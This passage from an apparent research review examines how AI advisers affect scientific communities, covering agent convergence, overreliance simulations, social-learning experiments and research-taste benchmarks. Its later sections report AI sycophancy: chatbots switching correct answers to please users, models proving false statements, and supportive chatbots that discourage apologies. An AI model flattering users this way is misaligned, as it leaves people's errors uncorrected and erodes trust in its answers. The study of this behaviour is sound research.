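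### Disagreement that disappears after seeing the best examples

AI agents that disagree when they work alone may still converge after seeing the same examples of good work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about ten years of trading in one investment fund. The agents disagreed considerably, often because they used different measures. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found it rising by about 6% a year, while those that counted shares found it falling by about 5%.

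Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread of results almost unchanged. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. Among agents whose choice of measure converged, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. The agents seem to have imitated the reports rather than weighed their arguments. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

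This helps reconcile the study by Alizadeh and colleagues with the model by Fazelpour and colleagues. Repeated runs of one agent can produce varied work, but showing every run the same few successes removes much of that variety, as the uniform adviser does in the simulation. An assistant that searched the literature for the most admired method would be more like that adviser than an assistant that designed each study from scratch.

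Even before the agents saw the examples, they had left out some human approaches. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the method based on relative changes that 58% of human teams had chosen in a similar study. Gao and Xiao note that the wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged this. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared human and AI analyses of whether footballers with darker skin receive more red cards. It reports that 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the AI ones found that they do, but the AI conclusions formed two tight clusters while the human ones were spread more evenly. The section "Measurements of real AI advisers and real scientific fields" covers whether published research has narrowed.

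### Several language models instead of one

If copies of one model tend to agree, a community might do better with several different models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested a related idea about models learning from text written by other models. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models. Each model trained on its share, then wrote new text. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the models for further training, and repeated the process for ten rounds. They scored the models on how well they predicted real Wikipedia text.

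A single model did best at first, because the real text was not split among several models, but it then deteriorated quickly. Four models did best on average over ten rounds. With larger models, the best number rose to 16. Replacing a tenth of the artificial text with real text in each round narrowed the differences but did not remove the advantage of having several models.

In this design, each model trains on less text when there are more models. Hodel and West suggest that this partly explains the effect, since training on less text does less harm once the text is poor. They add that a model learns more from others' output than from its own, and their further tests indicated that the amount of text could not explain the whole effect. The score measures how accurately the models predict text, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the range of ideas a scientific community would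 keep.

The benefit also requires models that really differ, and the ones researchers use may not. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gave 12 leading models from four companies tasks based on about 100 papers in materials science and biology. The models' hypotheses were so similar that asking several models produced little more variety than asking one model repeatedly.

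Gao and Xiao found larger differences between models in their choice of methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of Claude Sonnet agents chose one family of measures, while all Claude Opus agents chose another. In a separate check, 34 of 35 Codex agents measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of 150 Claude agents. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) also found that changing the model shifted the distribution of results. Using several models may therefore diversify a field's methods more than its ideas.

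### When colleagues change how much people rely on AI

Fazelpour and colleagues set the rate of AI use in advance, but real researchers may learn from one another how much to use AI. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who, on each of a series of tasks, can work alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. People who check the answer learn how good it was, while those who accept it unchecked get a weaker and overly favourable impression. Good evidence about the AI therefore comes only from people who test it, as with theory B in the bandit model.

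Learning from colleagues makes people's trust in the AI more alike but does not by itself raise or lower the average. Biswas proves this for belief averaging when everyone has equal influence. It also holds on average when influence is unequal, if everyone's experiences come from the same kinds of task and influential people's experiences are not systematically better or worse than other people's.

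In simulations, Biswas measured overreliance on AI by scoring each wrong answer that someone accepted without checking as 1 and each partly right one as 0.5. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the average score was 0.30 or 0.31 per task whether the network was random or had prominent hubs. Counting the same source twice also made no difference, because the repeated experiences were no more favourable to the AI than the others.

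Average reliance did change under two conditions:

- **Influential people passed on their trust itself, and it differed from everyone else's.** When the best-connected people started out cautious, average trust fell from 0.53 to 0.46 and overreliance from 0.30 to 0.27. When they started out trusting, average trust rose slightly but behaviour hardly changed.
- **Seeing colleagues accept unchecked answers made doing so more attractive.** As Biswas strengthened this effect, the share of tasks in which people checked the AI fell from 29% to 0.2%, and overreliance rose to 0.52.

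Checking declined gradually, which would make the decline harder to notice in a real workplace. The shape of the network made no difference to the decline, whereas Weatherall and O'Connor found that conformity did less harm in sparse networks. In their model, different neighbourhoods could favour different practices, but in this one social pressure pushes everyone towards unchecked use.

Biswas also compared remedies in a community where people checked the AI in only 4% of tasks. Making checking easier raised this to 12%, weakening the influence of unchecked use by 40% raised it to 17%, and letting people see when colleagues checked raised it to nearly 100%. The last result depends on the generous assumption that seeing a colleague check is more than three times as influential as seeing one not check. When that influence was weaker, checking recovered only partially.

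### What simulated researchers leave out

Researchers in the model by Fazelpour and colleagues see at once whether advice has helped and cannot hold a false belief, so bad advice wastes one round and does no further damage. A real team might spend years on an unsuitable method before finding out, and it is most likely to ask for help where it cannot judge the answer. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore expect unsuitable advice to do more harm in practice.

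The same omission makes personalised advice look safer than it may be. An adviser with enough information about a researcher's methods to tailor its suggestions could also detect her opinions and confirm them. Fazelpour and colleagues warn that personalisation could strengthen confirmation bias or polarisation, an effect their model cannot represent. They say their results are not a general endorsement of personalisation.

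The simulated researchers also have no career incentives. A real scientist gets little credit for being second to a result, which gives her a reason to avoid the approach that the AI recommends to everyone. But the early gains from AI go to the person who uses it, while the whole field loses diversity, so competition might increase use beyond the level that is best for the community. Fazelpour and colleagues leave both possibilities for future work, along with the effects of giving only some researchers access to the AI.

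In the model, consulting the AI always replaces a researcher's own exploration. An AI system that ran experiments itself while its users continued theirs could add to the community's exploration, but it would still narrow what the field explores if every copy chose the same experiments.

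## Experiments on how people use repeated and confirming information

Agents in network models follow fixed rules, such as Bayes' rule or belief averaging. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people follow these rules, usually by paying volunteers for correct answers to small puzzles.

### Cascades in the laboratory

In 1997, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory of information cascades on students. They secretly picked one of two urns that held different mixtures of balls. Each student in turn drew a ball in private and then publicly guessed which urn it came from. When the early guesses clearly favored one urn, later students usually guessed the same urn, even if their own ball suggested the other.

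People follow others less readily than the theory predicts. In 2010, the economist Georg Weizsäcker re-analysed 13 experiments of this kind. He found that when people would have earned more by following earlier guesses than by trusting their own signal, most still trusted it. The average person abandoned their signal only when the odds that it was wrong reached about 2 to 1, although any odds above even would have justified the switch.

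This stubbornness can help the group. In the earlier example of a new laboratory technique, signals were right 70% of the time, and Ben tossed a coin when his signal contradicted Ana's choice. If Ben overweighted his own signal, he would follow it instead. He would do no worse, and the people after him could always infer his signal from his choice. Chloe would still copy two matching choices, because the odds would be 2.3 to 1 that a contrary signal of her own was wrong. But only 16% of cascades would be wrong, compared with 25% when Ben tosses a coin.

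### Counting one source several times

In a 2019 study, the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested whether people allow for repetition when it is easy to detect. Participants estimated a number using information from four equally reliable computers, each of which produced its own estimate. Some participants saw all four estimates. Others saw the first computer's estimate and three reports, each of which averaged that estimate with one of the other three estimates.

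Suppose the first computer's estimate is 200 and the others' are all 100. People in the second group see 200, 150, 150 and 150. A careful person can work out the original figures and average them to get 125. Someone who averages the four numbers on the screen gets 162.5, because the first computer's estimate gets 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. Many participants ignored the repetition in this way. Most had the arithmetic skills to avoid the mistake, and their answers improved a lot when the experimenters drew their attention to the original estimates.

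Correcting for repetition is harder in real conversations, because it can mean subtracting someone's opinion. Suppose Kofi has evidence that favours a hypothesis by 3 to 1. Lena and Mia each hear his view, add weaker evidence of their own worth 1.5 to 1, and report odds of 4.5 to 1. Noah hears all three. He should multiply Lena's odds by Mia's and then divide by Kofi's, since both women have already counted his evidence. That gives 6.75 to 1, a credence of 0.87. If he multiplies all three, he gets about 61 to 1, a credence of 0.98.

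People seldom do this subtraction. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017) describes laboratory games in which Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker looked for this subtraction and found little of it. When everyone could see every earlier choice, people behaved more like rational learners than like naive ones who don't allow for repetition. In a more complicated network, where four people chose at a time, the naive rule predicted more of their choices. In a field experiment by Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, people who heard repeatedly from the same neighbours also failed to allow for repetition. So people seem to double-count more when the overlap is harder to trace.

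### Denser networks and worse guesses

Dasaratha and He proved that if everyone makes this mistake, extra links make a lasting error more likely, because the first few people's choices reach everyone else by more routes. They tested this prediction on 1,040 online workers in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019).

The workers took turns in groups of 40, guessing which of two equally likely answers was right. Each had a private signal that was correct 69% of the time and also saw some of the earlier guesses. The chance of seeing any given earlier guess was 25% in sparse networks and 75% in dense ones. There were 130 groups of each kind, and Dasaratha and He announced in advance that they would judge the groups by their last eight members.

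They then ran a variant in which the first 32 people saw nobody else's guess, so that the last eight received independent opinions.

| Share of the last eight who guessed correctly | Sparse network | Dense network |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier people had seen one another's guesses | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Earlier people had seen only their own signals | 68.2% | 72.5% |

In the first row, the improvement over a private signal alone is about twice as large in the sparse network as in the dense one. In the second row, where there is no repetition to neglect, the dense network does better. This reversal is good evidence that double counting caused the dense network's smaller improvement in the first row. Early members of a group benefited from dense networks, so accuracy averaged over all 40 members was about the same in both networks.

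Participants also made the opposite mistake of ignoring useful opinions. In both kinds of network in the main experiment, the last eight people went against their own signal in about 13% of cases, although those signals were wrong 31% of the time. In the sparse version of the variant, each of the last eight saw about eight independent guesses. If the earlier people had all followed their signals, a majority vote of those guesses and the person's own signal would have been right almost 90% of the time. Participants were right 68.2% of the time, no better than their private signals alone.

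Dasaratha and He calculate that in the dense network, the 33rd person in a group of rational learners would be right at least 96.8% of the time, far more often than the participants were. A model that describes people well would therefore need to include two errors, giving too little weight to other people as a whole and too much to the few whose views everyone repeats.

### Groups that search for a better solution

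In other experiments, groups search together for a good solution over many rounds, much like the simulated researchers of Fazelpour and colleagues. The results conflict on whether more communication helps.

In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16. Groups did better when information spread quickly, even though the problem had features that researchers had expected to favour networks that spread it slowly.

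Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found the reverse. Participants in groups of six each had 72 attempts to invent a remedy for a virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Two combinations each unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Combinations with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and combinations with B1 could lead to B2 and then B3. A group needed both A3 and B3 to go further.

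In the fully connected groups, everyone saw all the others' remedies after each attempt. The partly connected groups worked as three pairs, and from the 36th attempt members occasionally moved between pairs. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both A3 and B3, and all seven then combined them. None of the fully connected groups found both. Their remedies were better at first, because people usually adopted a successful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery. But this soon led everyone to develop the same line of remedies, and on average these groups produced their best remedy after only 35 attempts.

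Partly separating a group did not guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to take the same path, so they had nothing to combine.

Derex and Boyd attribute the disagreement to the task. Mason and Watts's participants searched a map for its richest spot and could reach any spot in a single move. A group stuck on a mediocre spot could escape with one lucky move, and good communication then spread the discovery. In the remedy task, nobody could move straight to B3. A group that had reached A3 would have had to return to much poorer remedies and work its way up, so hardly anyone had a reason to try.

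Earlier experiments by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), reported in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, support this explanation. Networks made up of local cliques did better on problems that required broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that required less exploration.

The closest of these studies to scientific work is a set of data-science competitions. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, recruited 180 people with statistical training to build models that predicted, for example, a large company's weekly sales. Each model could include or leave out any of 14 variables, which gave 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable or copy another person's whole model. Some groups were complete networks, where everyone could see everyone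 else's models, while in the others each person saw only four neighbours' models.

Brackbill and Centola ran eight pairs of competitions, and the sparser network won every time. If the networks were equally good, one of them would win all eight less than 1% of the time. After the first round, the average model in the complete networks was 69% better, but those groups then stopped improving. They never found the best possible model, whereas half the sparse groups did. People in both networks spent the same share of rounds exploring, so the sparse groups gained by searching in different places rather than searching more.

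The competition's rules made this outcome more likely. The software allowed only one change at a time and rejected any change that made a model worse, so participants could not accept a temporary loss or switch directly to a very different model of their own, as real statisticians can. Brackbill and Centola chose these rules to represent fields where people feel strong pressure to improve at every step, and their result applies best to such fields.

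How people copy may also matter. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which groups did better in slow networks when people copied their most successful contact, and in fast networks when they copied the most common solution. A field that imitates its leading laboratory therefore has more to gain from keeping its research groups partly separate than one that follows majority practice.

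### The missing test of the Zollman effect

These experiments compare sparse and dense networks, but none tests Zollman's explanation for the difference. In his model, an unlucky run of data leads everyone to stop testing the better theory. Dasaratha and He's participants received a signal whatever they believed, so they could not stop evidence from arriving. In the remedy and data-science tasks, people saw how well each solution scored, and groups failed by settling for a good solution rather than by rejecting the best one after bad luck. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which networks of people play Zollman's two-armed bandit.

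Such an experiment would have to be large. Zollman's simulated scientists failed about 3% of the time in a ring of ten and 11% of the time in a complete network. If people failed at the same rates, an experimenter would need around 155 groups of each kind, or about 3,100 people, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group might have to play for hundreds of rounds. An easier problem would take fewer rounds, but it would also reduce the difference in failure rates.

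The experimenter would also need to record how groups fail, because groups with the same average accuracy can fail in different ways. *Group problem solving* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2024) describes the human evidence for the benefits of sparse communication as mixed. In its simulations of 48 scientists over 2,000 rounds, very sparse and fairly dense networks both left about 80% of scientists with the right answer on average. In the sparse networks, a minority was wrong in most runs. In the dense ones, everyone was right in about three quarters of runs and everyone was wrong in the rest, so only the dense communities locked in on an error.

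Unlike the scientists in Zollman's model, real people might also leave the testing to others. Toyokawa, Kim and Kameda (2014) studied this risk in groups in *Human Collective Intelligence under Dual Exploration-Exploitation Dilemmas*.

### Looking for a rule with a confirming chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested their model of a confirming adviser on 557 people recruited online, using an adapted version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and rated how likely it was to be correct from 0 to 100. A chatbot gave them another example between rounds, so each person saw only two examples from it.

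All participants used GPT-5.1, but with different instructions. One version chose examples that fitted the participant's hypothesis. If she guessed "increases by 2", it might show her 8, 10, 12. Another chose examples that contradicted her hypothesis but followed the real rule, such as 2, 8, 14. A third gave random sequences of even numbers, regardless of her hypothesis. The unmodified version had no instructions about how to choose examples.

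| Chatbot's examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Unmodified chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version, which Batista and Griffiths instructed to praise the person's thinking, led 11.8% of people to the rule.

People who used the unmodified chatbot became slightly more confident, although almost all of them were wrong. This fits the model's prediction. Most people who saw random examples also failed, but they learned that their first idea was doubtful.

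The evidence is weaker for the comparison most relevant to flattery. Batista and Griffiths had planned to test whether confirming examples led to fewer discoveries than contradicting ones, but the difference (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The fivefold difference between random examples and the unmodified chatbot was highly significant, but that comparison was exploratory. Random examples may have worked best because they ruled out many hypotheses at once, whereas a sequence such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "increases by 2" but still fits "increases by the same amount each time".

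More people also dropped out of the random group, where about 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with about 2% in the confirming group. If those who left were the most frustrated or the least certain, the remaining ratings could be misleading. But drop-out is unlikely to explain the difference in discoveries. Even if a fifth of the random group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would still have been about 24%.

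The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot. In Wason's original puzzle, people chose their own test sequences and mostly picked ones that fitted their hypothesis. Participants who used the unmodified chatbot may therefore have done no worse than they would have alone, but they went without the help that a less agreeable source could have given them.

### When advice confirms a confident belief

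In many models of flattery, each agreement adds to a person's confidence. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured how much it adds. They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces, half of which were of people over 21. For each face, participants estimated how likely the person was to be over 21, saw an AI system's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the verdict.

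The AI was right about 76% of the time. It labelled 82.5% of the over-21s and 30% of the under-21s "over 21", so that label had a likelihood ratio of 2.75. The table compares participants' average answers with the answers a person would give if she used Bayes' rule and assumed that the AI's mistakes were unrelated to her own.

| Belief that the person is over 21 | AI's verdict | Belief after advice, by Bayes' rule | Participants' average belief after advice |
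|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Over 21 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| about 0.45 | Over 21 | 0.69 | about 0.53 |
| 0.70 | Over 21 | 0.87 | about 0.70 |
| 0.98 | Under 21 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Confirmation had almost no effect on people who were already confident. When people were at least 90% sure that a face was over 21 and the AI agreed, their answers changed by less than one percentage point on average. The limited room left on the scale was not the only reason, since Kovach and colleagues estimate that agreement stopped having a measurable effect once a person was more than 62% sure of "over 21" or 69% sure of "under 21".

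Contradiction had a much larger effect, especially on the most confident people, who moved by 20 to 29 points on average. In O'Connor and Weatherall's distrust model, by contrast, people give the least weight to those who disagree with them most. Few people have a reputation or a cause to defend when guessing a stranger's age, so the model may still describe disputes in which they do.

Responses varied widely around these averages. Participants left their answers unchanged 79% of the time, and 32 of the 377 never changed any. Fewer than half showed a clear point beyond which agreement stopped mattering. Half the participants learned the AI's accuracy and how often it made each kind of mistake, but they revised their beliefs in much the same way as the rest.

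The models of flattery may therefore overstate its effect. In the earlier illustration, a researcher with a credence of 0.55 in the worse theory heard five mistaken agreements and ended at 0.90. If she instead responded like the average participant, she would end between 0.62 and 0.69. Her colleagues would then need roughly 600 to 1,000 trials to change her mind, instead of 2,800. That is still about two to four times as many as if she had never asked for advice.

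But the AI in this experiment gave only a verdict, once per face. Batista and Griffiths's chatbot supplied examples, which look like new evidence, and confirming examples did raise people's confidence. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot also reported facts. The results are therefore stronger evidence against models in which mere agreement keeps adding confidence than against those in which an adviser supplies selected evidence.

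The experiments also suggest that flattery can do harm by leaving errors uncorrected. Someone who is wrongly confident that a face is over 21 may change her mind considerably when an honest AI contradicts her. A flattering AI would never contradict her, so she would keep her error even if its agreement didn't make her more confident. Most of the models account for the added confidence, but the lack of correction may matter more.

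### Advice that takes the user's side

People may respond differently when the question is about their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which 2,405 people in the United States considered personal conflicts. In two of them, participants imagined having behaved in a way that an online community had judged wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up either to support or to criticise them.

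People who received support felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and by about 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point in the real conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

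Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence. A warmer or colder tone did not affect their judgments either. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected, and participants often described the supportive chatbots as fair or honest.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from support and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which made a neutral condition hard to design. If these participants resembled those of Kovach and colleagues, criticism may account for most of the difference. Researchers who use a flattering AI in place of a critical colleague would still be worse off.

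Participants also preferred the supportive replies. They rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to consult the same source again. This gives companies a reason to keep their systems agreeable. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* had the opposite preference. The subject may explain the difference, because someone in a quarrel may want an ally, while someone making a practical decision wants the right answer. A scientist asking about her favourite theory might want both. No experiment described here has directly compared quarrels with practical decisions.

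### From paid volunteers to researchers

Most of these participants were not scientists, and they had little reason to think hard. Half of Batista and Griffiths's participants, who were paid $1.10, finished within five and a half minutes. Dasaratha and He's participants usually took less than ten minutes and did not learn whether their guesses were right until the end. A researcher can spend months on a question, read the methods behind a result and learn over time which advisers are reliable. Enke and Zimmermann's participants improved when they looked at the original sources, which good researchers do routinely.

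Yet researchers also face harder versions of the same problems. Overlap is more difficult to trace between two review articles than between two averages on a screen, and people seem to double-count more as the network becomes more complicated. A scientist may also have built her career on a theory, while participants in the 2, 4, 6 task had no comparable stake in their guesses about the rule.

Evidence from radiologists suggests that expertise does not remove these errors. Kovach and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which radiologists judged X-rays with help from an AI. The radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight relative to their own opinion. The model that best fitted their judgments also assumed that they overlooked how much the AI's information overlapped with their own. Dasaratha and He's online workers made the same two kinds of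 mistake.

The directions of these effects are therefore more likely than their sizes to carry over to researchers. A modeler could reasonably assume that scientists underweight their colleagues' conclusions and double-count popular ones, but not that they stop responding to agreement at exactly 0.62. Each experiment with AI advisers also lasted only one sitting. Someone who consults the same adviser every day for a year might learn to discount its praise, or might stop asking anyone who would disagree.

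## Measurements of real AI advisers and real scientific fields

How much an AI adviser's opinion should sway a researcher depends on how often the adviser is right. Most of the models described so far assume a value for this accuracy. For example, the simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model assigns every reply a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Recent benchmarks have measured how well AI systems make some of the judgments researchers might ask them for, and the results differ sharply by the kind of judgment.

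### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict which of two research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The proposals concerned AI safety, a field where often no experiment can settle whether a project was worth doing. An AI wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher confidently scored the two proposals at least two points apart after discussion.

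The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's favourite 60% of the time. Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with her, would have picked it an estimated 77% of the time. No other model did clearly better than a coin flip.

If we treat the researcher's choice as correct, Fable 5's verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, and a colleague's has a ratio of 0.77/0.23, or 3.3. Three independent verdicts as good as Fable 5's would therefore provide about as much evidence as one colleague's. Asking Fable 5 three times would not produce independent verdicts, because its answers share the same biases. With 92 pairs, the margin of error puts Fable 5's accuracy between about 50% and 70%, and its likelihood ratio between about 1 and 2.3.

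The 77% figure applies only to clear cases. Before discussion, and counting judgments regardless of confidence, the researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and researchers err independently, this implies that each is right about 62% of the time. On an ordinary pair of proposals, a colleague's opinion may therefore be little more accurate than Fable 5's was on the clear ones.

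Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the models' mistakes. Some models changed their stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Models also overrated proposals that neatly answered the question they had been written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Similarly, a researcher who asks how to support her theory may get studies ranked by how well they would support it, when she needed to know which study was worth doing.

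A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and apparently could not search the web. Fable 5's results lend the objection some support, since its accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but no other model improved consistently with effort.

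### Choosing experiments

AI systems do far better when they can run experiments and see the results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight problems from AI research, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude. A separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful processor.

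Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to attempt the problems under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary.

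Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by late November. Mowshowitz warns that leaked information may have inflated its score, and suggests that the benchmark may measure experimental design more than research taste. Skill at choosing experiments did not carry over to choosing between proposals. Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the human standard on TasteVal, but it did not clearly beat chance on TASTE.

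### How one model can do both

The simplest explanation is that models get feedback in TasteVal but not in TASTE. A model that starts with a bad idea in TasteVal gets a poor score, usually within hours, and can try something else. A model in TASTE is not shown how the project it judged would have turned out. If a model could pick which of two changes to a method will help only 60% of the time, but could easily try both, the accuracy of its guess would hardly matter.

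Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the feedback mattered by hiding the scoring method on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54 times, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantages the models, because the experts could see their scores.

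The two benchmarks also differ in that TasteVal scores what an experiment achieved, while TASTE scores agreement with a researcher. A model would therefore lose a point on TASTE for recognizing a good proposal that the researcher had underrated. The researchers often disagreed with each other, so this may have happened in some cases, but it is unlikely to explain why nearly every model scored close to chance.

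TasteVal also doesn't require anyone to decide which problem deserves attention. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. Consistent with this, in Anthropic research on reducing faults such as deception in AI models, the best method that AI agents devised outperformed ideas from experienced researchers in a setting where benchmarks could score the results.

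In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches, which complicates the conclusion that AI systems are good at methods and bad at questions. However, the measure does not reward diversity, because an adviser that proposed exactly what the field was about to do anyway would get a perfect score, while a good idea that everyone else had overlooked would count as a miss.

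### What this means for the models of AI advice

An AI that runs experiments can bring a community new evidence, unlike the aggregator of Acemoglu and colleagues. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the earlier results. The models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the last score and making the best prediction that random variation allows. Fazelpour and colleagues' personalised adviser has access to the exact value of research strategies that nobody has tried. Real advisers are some way from that accuracy, even on problems with a clear score.

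In the cascade model of Lu and colleagues, people start to follow a shared AI once it is at least as accurate as their own impressions. By that rule, a sensible researcher would rely on her own judgment about which proposal to fund and follow the AI on which experiment to run. If researchers behave this way, their choice of experiments will become uniform before their choice of problems does.

Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, a weakness that matters particularly for the bandit model. The strongest human experts first repeated the same run to measure how much the result varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Skipping repeats does limited damage on TasteVal because the designers chose problems with little noise. In Zollman's simulations, however, 46% of batches pointed towards the worse theory, so an adviser that took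 each batch at face value would often recommend giving up the better one.

The models also supplied little novelty. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' solutions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had no new components either, so this may reflect the problems and the time limit as much as the models.

### How often models give in to the user

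These benchmarks test a model's judgment without indicating what answer the user hopes for. Researchers usually reveal their opinions when they ask for advice, and two studies from 2025 measured how this can affect models' answers to mathematical and medical questions.

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, in *SycEval*, put such questions to three chatbots and then disputed the answers. The chatbots changed their answers to suit the user in 58% of cases. The change was from wrong to right in 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in 15%. Anyone using such a figure to set the rate of flattery in a simulation needs to know which of these changes it counts. Even when a chatbot switches to the right answer, the user cannot tell from the switch who was right if the chatbot would have given in as readily to a bad objection.

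In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev tested models in a situation closer to that of a researcher with a mistaken theory. They altered competition problems to make the statements false, then asked the models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time.

Suppose a model accepts every true statement and 29% of false ones. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.29, or 3.4, about the same as a colleague's opinion had on TASTE. A mathematician who thought a statement had a 0.50 probability of being true could reasonably raise that to 0.78 after the model agreed. If the model accepted 70% of false statements, the ratio would be 1.4, and she should raise it only to 0.59. So a model can be noticeably sycophantic and still be worth consulting, as long as the user knows roughly how often it accepts false statements.

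The 29% probably includes some mistakes as well as flattery, since the models accepted false statements more often on problems that were difficult for them. It is therefore not equivalent to the quantity in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, which is the share of replies that flatter. An experimenter could separate flattery from mistakes by presenting the same false statement once as the user's own belief and once as a stranger's, and counting only the difference between the two failure rates as flattery.

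Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a model can often check a proof. Models agree with users more readily when no such check exists. Cheng and colleagues, whose experiments on personal conflicts are described earlier, also compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. How easily a model can check a scientist's account of her favourite theory probably depends on the field. Companies have since replaced the models in all three studies, and the newer models may agree with users more or less often.

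### A claim that gained authority through citation

Researchers repeated and selected evidence long before AI systems did, and historians can follow the process in the citation record. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta-amyloid, a protein best known for building up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres.

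Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations that connected them. Only a few of the papers reported experiments that tested it. Of the 214 citations to the early evidence, 94% went to four papers whose data supported the claim and 6% went to six papers whose data weakened or contradicted it. That is about 50 citations for each supportive paper and two for each critical one. A reader who followed five of those citations at random would have had a 73% chance of finding no critical paper.

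The supportive evidence was partly redundant. All four papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Reviews and other papers without original data then repeated the claim, and some authors cited earlier hypotheses as established fact. Greenberg found the same citation habits in successful applications for government research grants, so the citations may have affected which experiments received funding.

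The case combines two of the faults described at the start of this reference. Readers saw a slanted selection of genuine results, as in the selective-sharing model of Weatherall and colleagues. Readers could also mistake repetition for confirmation, which is the persuasion bias that DeMarzo and colleagues describe. Authors who each cite the papers that support their argument will together produce the same pattern, even without a propagandist.

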